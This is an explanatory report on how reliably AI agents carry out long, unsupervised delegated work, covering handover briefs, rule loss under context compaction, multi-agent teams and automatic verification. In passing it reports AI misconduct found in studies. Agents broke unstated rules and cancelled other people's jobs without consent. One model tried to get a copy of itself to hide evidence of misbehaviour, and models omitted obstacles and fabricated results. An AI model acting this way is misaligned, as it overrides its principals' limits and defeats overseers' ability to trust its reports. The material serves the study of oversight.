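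### What happens to documents that nobody checks

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the effect of leaving errors uncorrected. They had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python code. Each edit came with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so the researchers could measure damage without anyone writing a correct answer.

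Each test chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. The model saw only the current documents, the next instruction and some related files it didn't need. After each round trip, a program written for that field compared the result with the original. For a recipe, it compared ingredients, steps and tips, and ignored harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

After 20 edits, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss or corruption across all 19 models was 50%. Python was the only field in which most models, 17 of the 19, kept at least 98% of the content. The best model reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

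A few large failures, round trips in which the score fell by ten points or more, accounted for over 80% of the loss for each of the three strongest models. If a check had caught only those failures, and the model had then redone the edits correctly, the average loss would have been about 4%. This is close to the hazard model, in which work goes well until one error spoils it. But the failure rate was not constant. Claude 4.6 Opus had a large failure in the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. At that rate, 77% of runs would have had one by the tenth round trip, but only 50% did. Differences between documents probably explain this, as they may in METR's data. The same edits were repeated, so a model that had handled them once was likely to handle them again.

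Short trials poorly predicted performance over long runs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Scores fell further with larger documents. For GPT 5.4, every additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. In tests of 100 edits, the losses slowed but didn't stop, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60%.

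Laban and colleagues also gave four of the models a simple harness with tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse, by six points on average, partly because they had more text to keep track of. The strongest models' errors are also harder to notice, because these models mostly altered content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it. A wrong number in a complete table is harder to spot than a missing row.

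Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper drew attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, not as a measure of task success or user satisfaction. The harness was deliberately simple, and commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialized tools. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what unchecked errors do than of how well a carefully managed agent performs. The models tested also date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores have risen fast, with OpenAI's models going from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test in 16 months.

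### Splitting a job and voting on each step

A system can make every step more reliable instead of checking finished stretches. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes.

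The MAKER system used a separate model call for each move, repeated that call several times, and accepted an answer only if it won a vote. This let it complete the whole puzzle without an error. A simple rule of accepting the first answer to receive three votes was enough.

Voting reduces mistakes because a wrong answer is accepted only if it reaches three votes first. With an error rate of ε per call, the chance of that is about 10ε³, even if all wrong answers agree with each other. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is one in 100 million. Over a million moves, the expected number of mistakes falls from a thousand to about 0.01, for roughly three times as many calls. In the experiment too, nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move.

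Voting works only if errors are independent, and a few moves needed many more votes than chance would explain. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding suspicious answers, such as very long or badly formatted ones, before counting votes. But voting can't help with a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the same wrong answer comes up 60% of the time, it wins a first-to-three vote 68% of the time. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more votes would not have helped with those.

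Few real jobs can be split into steps the way this puzzle can. A model only needs to know the positions of the discs and the previous move, so a fresh call needs no other memory of the run. Each step also has exactly one right move, which makes votes easy to count. But two good fixes to a program may share almost no lines, and a system that compares their text would count them as disagreeing. Some work is more like the puzzle, such as searching a huge collection of documents for a few facts, but METR counts that as many short tasks rather than one long one.

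The hardest condition to meet is that someone must know the steps before the work begins. The puzzle has a known rule for choosing every move, and the researchers put it in the instruction. In the debugging that METR regards as typical of long tasks, nobody can write down step 40 until they have seen what is still broken after step 39.

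## How work is handed over to agents

When nobody knows the steps of a job beforehand, the principal has to give the agent a goal and let it work out the steps. The agent fills any gap in the instruction with a guess. A person following the work can correct a wrong guess within minutes, but in an unattended run the agent may build on it for hours.

### What a handover contains

A colleague who has worked on the accounts for years might need only the instruction "Fix the wrong totals on invoices that mix two currencies", but an agent needs more. The principal would state the goal as a condition that someone can check, such as that every total equals the sum of its lines, converted at the rate on the invoice date. They would tell the agent to leave the refund code alone, work on a copy of the customer database, and start by reading certain files, including the finance department's rounding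 policy. They would ask for the changed code, a test that fails on the old code, and a list of every invoice whose total changed. The principal would still decide whether to send customers corrected invoices. They would also tell the agent to stop and ask if the rounding policy contradicts the code, but to make a note and carry on if a file merely has a confusing name.

The list of changed invoices takes the agent almost no effort to produce and makes its work much easier to check, because an accountant can calculate ten of the listed totals by hand in a few minutes.

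*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes tasks by eleven characteristics. Two of these matter most when nobody is watching the agent: how easily someone can verify the result and how easily someone can undo it. For example, a principal might let an agent draft an email but send it personally, because sending can't be undone. Under the proposal's rule of "contract-first decomposition", a task is delegated only if its outcome can be verified precisely. Otherwise, it is split until each piece suits an available check, such as a unit test. The rule works well for processing invoices, but less well for a question like which research direction to pursue, where the pieces may be as hard to judge as the whole.

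If writing the brief takes 20 minutes and checking the result takes ten, the principal gains nothing by delegating a half-hour job. Tomašev and colleagues call this limit a complexity floor, below which it is better to do a short, low-stakes task directly. They also worry that agents rarely question what they are told. Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current models, that zone covers nearly every instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can travel down a whole chain of agents, each delegating to the next.

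### What a vague instruction costs

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when parts of the handover are missing and nobody answers the agent's questions. The researchers took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context (the inputs and other information needed to do the work) or the constraints either vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers judged every result against the complete instruction.

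| Instruction | Task completed | Constraints obeyed | Both | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
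| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

A missing constraint is more dangerous than a missing goal, because the principal will notice a missing goal when the work isn't done. When a constraint was missing, agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. The 4.7% overstates the problem for ordinary work, since the researchers supplied restricted tools that offered a forbidden route, and an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen. Still, the agents did not act cautiously when the instructions left the limits unstated.

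Agents also seldom asked about missing constraints. The researchers estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that asked a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. Success rose by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only three when the constraints were. Those gains imply that agents asked in just under a third of the runs without a goal and in about 4% of the runs without constraints. Missing constraints are harder to notice than a missing goal because the task looks like one that never had any constraints. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted operations and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs.

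How often agents asked about missing information depended on the harness as well as the model. On the incomplete versions of the tasks, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Runs were limited to five minutes, so they show how agents respond to missing information but not how far the damage would spread over a day.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, let agents ask a simulated user questions. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every task when no information was missing. Its success rate fell to 60.5% with one piece of information removed and 38.7% with two. When it could ask questions, the rate rose to 73.7% and 80.6% respectively. The drops are steep partly because half of the incomplete tasks were ones that agents had always failed in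 trials.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether vague wording is worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a gap was more likely to make them ask. In *AM-Bench*, missing information did more harm. The difference may depend on whether anyone answers the agent's questions. Without answers, a vague goal still gives the agent some information, and agents in *AM-Bench* succeeded twice as often with a vague goal as with a missing one. With the estimated answers included, the order reversed, and the success rate was 31.6% for a vague goal and 36.6% for a missing one. The order did not reverse for context or constraints.

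An agent's questions interrupt someone, and work may stop until the answer comes. If the agent asks something at 2 a.m. and the principal reads it at 9 a.m., the run loses seven hours unless the handover gives the agent other work to do while it waits.

### Ten days at Salesforce

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) describes a Salesforce project in which an agent worked for ten days while its principal checked in once a day. The agent had to reproduce a published reinforcement learning result in both a small model and a large one. The result was that a model training on attempts made by an older version of itself collapses if the attempts are too old, and that a mathematical correction prevents the collapse.

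The harness is an answer to seven bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Why it arises | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The principal is usually away | A clock wakes the agent, which follows a written goal and the principal's earlier answers |
| Horizon | The job outgrows any context window | Each level of the system reads a short summary of the level below |
| State | Every process ends before the job does | Files hold everything the agent needs |
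| Delegation | The work is too much for one process | Written briefs go down and evidence comes back |
| Correctness | Nobody checks each step, and errors build up | The agent fixes its tests in advance, and a separate session reviews the evidence |
| Resilience | Every component fails at some point | Monitors restart failed sessions from the files |
| Cost | The best model is too expensive for all the work | Cheaper models try first |

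The system has seven levels, from a single tool call lasting seconds to the week-long goal. Worker agents and ordinary programs occupy the bottom two, and the principal occupies the top two. The driver, an agent that runs on the most capable model, occupies the levels in between. It may read no more than 40 lines of raw output from any log, and has to delegate the rest and read a summary.

The driver works in separate sessions, each started by a clock. It first reads a checkpoint file, the principal's past decisions, the plan and the open experiments. It then applies the rules it wrote earlier, decides what to do, starts the work, and sets the time of the next wake-up. The harness keeps the session open until the driver has updated the checkpoint. In the eight days that the clock was running, it woke the driver 211 times, or about once every 55 minutes. The driver's context was reset 47 times,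 and each time the driver resumed the job from the files.

Workers received their work in briefs, each a single file giving the task, the goal, the kind of model to use, the files to read, the constraints and what to return. Of the 438 worker sessions, 403 used a routine model and 35 used a stronger one. For open-ended work, the driver could also steer the worker by writing directives, which the worker reread before every action. The worker wrote its plan and results into a progress file.

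Steering had its clearest effect when the large model had to train on a single machine. After three worker sessions without steering, each training step took 958 seconds and the workers hadn't explained why. The driver then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood, each with a prediction, and issued a new directive every 30 minutes while one worker ran trials. By the end of that session, a step took 180 seconds. The strong worker model wasn't needed, which suggests that the workers had lacked direction more than ability. But the direction came from the most capable model in the system, so steering added ability as well as management. The steered session also followed three others that may have already ruled out some causes.

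### Review and escalation in the campaign

A reviewer read the plan and the evidence before the agent used much computation or made a claim. The reviewer was a new session of a top-tier model with no conversation history, so it had not followed the reasoning behind the plan. Its 30 reviews produced seven critical findings. In one case, the reviewer found a way to satisfy the automatic checker for the driver's new, harder set of tasks without solving them. In another, it found that a planned rule for stopping an experiment would have compared one version with a temporary dip in the other.

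The harness gave each piece of work to the cheapest model that could plausibly do it, and a model one tier up reviewed the result. Work that failed went back with comments, and after a second failure it moved up a tier. Work could start with the strong model if a mistake would have serious consequences. Sessions with the strong model made up 8% of all worker sessions and 14% of the spending on workers, so they cost about 1.9 times as much as routine ones on average. The principal received 25 escalations, or two or three a day, and made nine decisions that the harness reserved for a person.

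The agent also learned from mistakes in a limited sense, by changing its files. If a worker watching a running job finishes before the job does, expensive machines stand idle until the next wake-up. The first time this happened, the driver added a rule to every brief. After it happened again, the rule became a lock in the harness that stopped a worker from ending its session while its job was running, and the problem did not come back. This is a reason to enforce the most important constraints in software instead of written instructions.

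The agent reproduced the published result in about 40 experiments, and used 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU-hours it was allowed (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that train models). Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign "an existence proof rather than a benchmark". The campaign was a single run, and nobody tested the same models on the same task in a simpler harness or without the reviewer, so the results don't show which parts of the design were necessary. The task also had an unusually clear goal, because the answer had already been published.

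Other developers have arrived at similar designs. In an early harness by Anthropic, one agent turned a product description into a task list, and another built the features one at a time and left files for the next session. A later version had separate agents to plan, build and evaluate. Some parts of these designs compensate for weaknesses in particular models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as its context window filled, so engineers added context resets. It adds that such fixes can become outdated as models improve.

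### How instructions get lost

Compaction can drop an agent's instructions, so the Salesforce agent kept its instructions in files. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists summarising the record as the default method in three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether rules survive compaction. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then did a long stretch of unrelated work, the harness compacted the record, and the agent received a request that would break the rule. With the full record, none of the seven models broke the rules. After one compaction, they broke them 30% of the time. Models never given the rules broke them 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rules' effect.

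Violations depended almost entirely on whether the summary included the rule. There were none when it did, and the rate was 38% when it didn't. Violations of company rules rose most, by 50 points, compared with six points for norms such as not revealing personal data, which models tend to follow without being told. "Leave the refund code alone" is the more vulnerable kind of rule, because nothing in a model's training would suggest it.

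Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and every test ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in normal use. Repeated compaction may make long runs worse. Violations reached 78% after four rounds in Chen's tests, and the Salesforce driver went through 47 resets.

Chen attributes the failure to the harness, not the model. The evidence is that an agent running on the model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of tests when GLM-5.1 had also written the summary, but in 53% when DeepSeek's model had. This shows that the low rate did not come from the agent's own caution. But models wrote the summaries, and some wrote much safer ones than others, so a model's ability still matters when it writes the summary.

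If the harness copies the rule word for word into the context after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens, violations return to zero. Agents with a rule pinned this way still completed 99% of the permitted requests. A rule in the system message, the standing instruction that many harnesses never compact, was equally safe. Pinning only works if someone has written the rule down as a rule, so it can't protect something the principal only implied.

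Facts about the work are harder to protect, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) models the problem as a game in which the summariser chooses what to keep and an opponent then picks what the agent will need. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that exact numbers and exceptions are usually lost first. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that an agent had completed without compaction and had various models compact the record partway through. Agents then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best of these models. Some agents reconsidered options they had already ruled out, or lost track of a file they had found.

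Agents benefit from being able to look things up in the original record. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found in tests that agents later retrieved material from 3.5% to 18.6% of their compactions, depending on the model. Without that record, they would have had to redo the work or guess.

### Surviving a crash

An agent can also lose its place when the computer running it fails. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a factory. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. A server may well restart in that time.

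Durable execution is a way of writing software so that a job can continue after a crash. The system records the result of each step that involves the outside world. When the program restarts, it begins from the top and skips every step that has a recorded result, which returns it to where it stopped.

An agent can repeat an action if the system fails before recording the result. Suppose the agent sends an order for 500 parts and the server fails before it saves the supplier's reply. When the program restarts, it finds no result for that step and orders another 500. In the Microsoft post *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents*, Dresher (2026) warns that steps run "at least once, not exactly once". The usual protection is to give each order a fixed identifier, so that the supplier's system can reject a second order with the same identifier.

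Durable execution also does not make a decision right. If the agent chose a bad supplier before the crash, it will still have that supplier after recovering. The price may also have risen while the manager was deciding, leaving the agent with approval for an offer that no longer exists. Dresher (2026), in *Durable Task in the Real World*, divides responsibilities between the durable system and the application for several kinds of job. For an AI agent, the durable system can handle the wait for approval and the recovery. The application has to make sure that the agent carries out the approved proposal, because a model asked again may write a different one. It also has to make sure that the agent's tools are safe to run again.

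### One agent or several

A principal can hand a large job to one agent or to a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 260 configurations, with the same tools and total computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

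Teams of agents spend part of their budget on communication. If every agent can message every other, four agents have six possible pairs and 16 agents have 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency did not change in proportion to team size, and that a fixed communication structure kept the overhead down. Teams also amplify errors. Kim and colleagues measured an amplification of 17.2 times when agents worked separately and pooled their answers, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first.

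Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds for newer models, teams should be losing their advantage on much routine work. It may not hold, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results. Teams and single agents also had equal budgets, which put teams at a disadvantage they might not have in an office, where a principal may be willing to pay for more computation to finish sooner.

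Dividing a job into roles gives no advantage by itself if the same model plays all of them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, one agent taking each role in turn can reproduce a team's behaviour at no greater cost. Any benefit has to come from something else, such as working in parallel or using a reviewer that starts with a clean context, as at Salesforce.

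### When no agent owns the result

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team can also neglect something a single agent would have looked after. They asked AI agents to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager split it among eight coders.

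Programs written by teams caught fewer cases. The share caught fell by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and by about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but by only one and five points for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so stronger models did not always have wider gaps.

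The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed patients at risk, they were less likely to fix the problem if it lay outside their own part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure warrants some caution because the model that labelled these behaviours had been told how each run turned out. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

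Code review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy changed how the work was handed over. The manager wrote a safety document before dividing the work, and one coder was made responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code. All the models were Anthropic's, so other developers' models may behave differently.

Agents have a harder problem when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their overnight jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. Many agents did nothing,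 and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, and total scores were usually higher when they did.

Copies of one model may also make the same choice at the same moment. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents crowded onto the same option and left capacity unused. For one model, giving each agent a different private number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 out of eight, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Another model did not use the numbers.

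Better instructions prevented most of the failures in Paliskara and colleagues' tests. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each urgent patient's agent had to get a same-day appointment, and the routine patient who lost the slot needed a new one. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents managed this 70.5% of the time. The researchers then told the agents not to accept any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions. The model was therefore already capable of the work, but the researchers wrote the instructions after studying how the teams had failed, and someone delegating a new kind of job has no such failures to study.

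## Automatic checks on finished work

Even complete instructions prevent only some of an agent's mistakes, and in an unattended run nobody is there to notice the rest. An automatic check can replace a person only if it catches most faults. Running a check more often hardly helps if it misses a fifth of faulty work, so the kind of check matters more than how often it runs.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, sorts checks into eight tiers, from formal proof at the top to a model's opinion at the bottom. The table lists five kinds of verifier that can work without a person, roughly from strongest to weakest.

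| Verifier | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows from the listed axioms | A statement that differs from the problem people meant |
| Comparison with a working original | Two programs and a set of inputs | Both gave the same output on those inputs | Differences on other inputs, and faults in the original |
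| Test suite | A program and a set of examples or rules | The program behaved correctly in the cases that ran | Cases nobody thought of, and misunderstandings behind the tests |
| Model reviewer | The work and the instruction | Another model found nothing it judged wrong | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent wrote | Very little | Anything the agent overlooked or left out |

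The order isn't strict. A thorough test suite is worth more than a comparison on a handful of inputs.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the steps before it. OpenAI uses Lean, a programming language designed for such proofs. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends on a small core program, the kernel, and not on how the proof was found.

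In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which means that a smooth flow can break down. According to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), about 10,000 agents searched for the proof for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. If every agent ran throughout the search, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of continuous running. People could not have supervised all of that work, but they didn't need to, because Lean could check the final proof without any record of the search.

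A check that almost never accepts a wrong answer is especially valuable when agents make many attempts. Suppose 10,000 agents each submit a proof and only one proof is right. A proof checker would pass only the right one, but a reviewer who accepts 1% of bad proofs would pass about 100 bad ones along with it, and the principal would not know which to believe.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a theorem is about every fluid that meets three conditions, and a mistake in the formal version makes the conditions contradict each other. No fluid meets them, so any claim about "every such fluid" is trivially true, and Lean accepts the proof. A proof can also rest on an added axiom that assumes the hard part. So someone has to read the statement and the list of axioms, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

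OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, presented solutions that a model found for roughly $2,000 in tokens, at list prices. The model then formalised every argument in Lean. An accompanying file lists twelve main results, where to find each one in the Lean code, and the axioms it uses. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a reader who wants to check the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so at that point no human referee had confirmed that the statements were the right ones.

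### The October release

OpenAI's next large release was only partly formalised. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI revised fourteen more the same day and made further fixes later in the month.

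Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%. The three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete Lean proof, because a sign error that breaks an argument would have made the check fail. Withdrawals and revisions affected 2.4% of the manuscripts on the first day. That figure depends on how much people could read in a day, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain.

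Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that even for the formalised results, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. They also report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore failed on about nine in ten, and someone had to separate the apparent successes from the failures. Where there was no formal proof, this sorting must have relied on weaker checks. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which described its attempts at ten research problems in February, had already warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

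Some mathematicians want more than formal verification. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and doesn't count a result as known until he has studied it and convinced himself. This matters in mathematics, where people want to understand why a theorem is true, but it matters less to a principal who has delegated a job and only needs to know that the answer is right. Lean is an unusually good authority for that purpose, since anyone can run the check again.

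### Comparison with a working original

Few office tasks can be stated formally, but some have a working example to copy. One is decompilation, the recovery of readable source code from a finished program. In 2026 hobbyists used AI to decompile commercial video games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because they can check the result automatically against the original game.

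The strictest version of this check requires the recovered code to compile into the same bytes as the original. Identical files behave the same way, so a match is nearly as good as a proof that the recovered code does what the original did. But a match doesn't show that the code is readable, and the recovered code has every fault of the original.

More often, the new program only has to behave like the old one. For this case Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, recommends running both programs on randomly selected inputs. If a fault shows up on a share *f* of inputs, then the chance that *n* random inputs all miss it is

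(1 − *f*)^*n*

A test with a thousand random inputs will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one input in 100, but it will miss a fault that affects one in 100,000 99% of the time. Finding rare faults requires inputs designed to trigger them, such as a refund on an invoice that mixes currencies.

In the invoice job described earlier, the old accounting program calculated single-currency invoices correctly. The agent can therefore run the old and new versions on every such invoice from the past five years, and any total that changes is a new fault. The old totals for invoices that mix two currencies are the errors the agent is supposed to fix, so it needs another source of correct answers for those.

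### Test suites

That source is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software and compare the results with what somebody expected. A test checks only the cases it runs. It also depends on its writer's understanding of the requirements, which is a serious weakness when the agent writes both the program and the tests. If company policy is to convert currencies at the rate on the invoice date, but the agent believes it is the rate on the payment date, it will probably make the same mistake in the test, and the test will pass.

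Osmani similarly warns that a test that replaces parts of a system with simple stand-ins can pass while the feature is broken, because the test can rest on the same misunderstanding as the agent's work. Osmani prefers a few end-to-end tests that sign up, add an item to the cart, pay, and look for a confirmation, as a customer would. These are harder to pass by accident because the whole system has to work. They are also slower and less predictable, and if a test sometimes fails when nothing is wrong, an agent may learn to rerun it instead of looking for a fault.

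In property-based testing, the tester states a rule instead of choosing example inputs and outputs, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. For instance, sorting a list should never change how many items it has, and sending the same order twice should have the same effect as sending it once. Another common rule is that decoding an encoded value should give back the original. Laban and colleagues used this idea when they had models undo their own edits. When the tool finds a failure, it reduces the input to the smallest one that still fails, which makes the fault easier to locate.

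Random inputs keep an agent from testing only the cases it had in mind, but they don't correct a wrong rule. For example, a rule that each invoice total equals the sum of its converted lines would hold for thousands of random invoices even if every conversion used the wrong date. The principal can prevent this by stating the date in the rule or by supplying one old invoice that an accountant worked out by hand.

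### Model reviewers

No test can cover a question such as whether a report supports its conclusion. For such questions, a principal can have a second model read the work. The second model can consider almost anything, including whether the tests are the right ones, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the work is sound. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 chemistry system in which GPT-4, evaluating its own results, could not reliably tell correct ones from flawed ones. Newer models are surely better at this, but they can still miss the same errors as the model that did the work.

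Suppose half of an agent's mistakes come from misconceptions that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer catches 80% of the others. It then misses 60% of all mistakes. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind lowers the share missed to 52%, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. If the reviewers' errors were independent of each other and of the worker's, two reviewers that each missed 60% would together miss 36%, and five would miss 8%.

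Reviewers can also be too strict. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jin and Chen on "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements. A false alarm wastes time, and it can do more harm if an unsupervised agent changes correct code in response.

Starting a reviewer in a new session, as at Salesforce, can make it more independent because the worker's reasons for each decision can't influence it. However, review did not reliably close the safety gap in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents.

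Another reason to limit what the worker can tell the reviewer is that the worker might ask it to help hide misbehaviour. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A reviewer that receives only the instruction and the finished work does not see such messages.

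A new session doesn't help with a misconception in the model itself. If a model misreads the currency policy, a second copy may well misread it the same way. A model from a different developer might not, but a test written before the work began is safer, because neither the worker nor the reviewer can shape it to fit the code.

A reviewer's objections are more useful when they come with evidence. If the reviewer has to supply an input that makes the program fail, the harness can test the objection by running the program on that input. The check then no longer depends on the reviewer's opinion, at least for faults that an example can expose.

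### The agent's own report

Every run ends with a report, and for many jobs the principal reads nothing else. An honest report saves a lot of checking because the agent can identify the steps it skipped and the parts it is unsure about, but nothing forces the agent to include this information.

In November 2026, OpenAI found that its newest models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the harness can correct at least part of the problem.

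An agent that can't find last month's exchange rates may use this month's, finish the job and report success. The numbers would look plausible, and a test that used the same file of rates would pass. The harness's record would still contain the failed attempt to open the missing file, even if the report omits it. A simple search for error messages could find that attempt, or another model could compare the record with the report.

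Agents' reports sometimes contain fabricated results, which are worse than omissions. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Fabrication is hard to detect from a written report alone. Rerunning the experiment makes it much easier to detect, but Ding and colleagues found that developers often don't publish what this requires. Of the 24 working research systems in their survey, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

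### Code that passes its tests and gets worse

Even an honest agent with good tests can produce work that causes trouble later. In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues measured what happens to a program when an agent keeps extending its own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files it left last time, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes what the program should do but leaves its internal structure to the agent, and the agent can't see the tests.

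In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. At first, the tool only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. If the agent scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it has to rewrite much of the program later.

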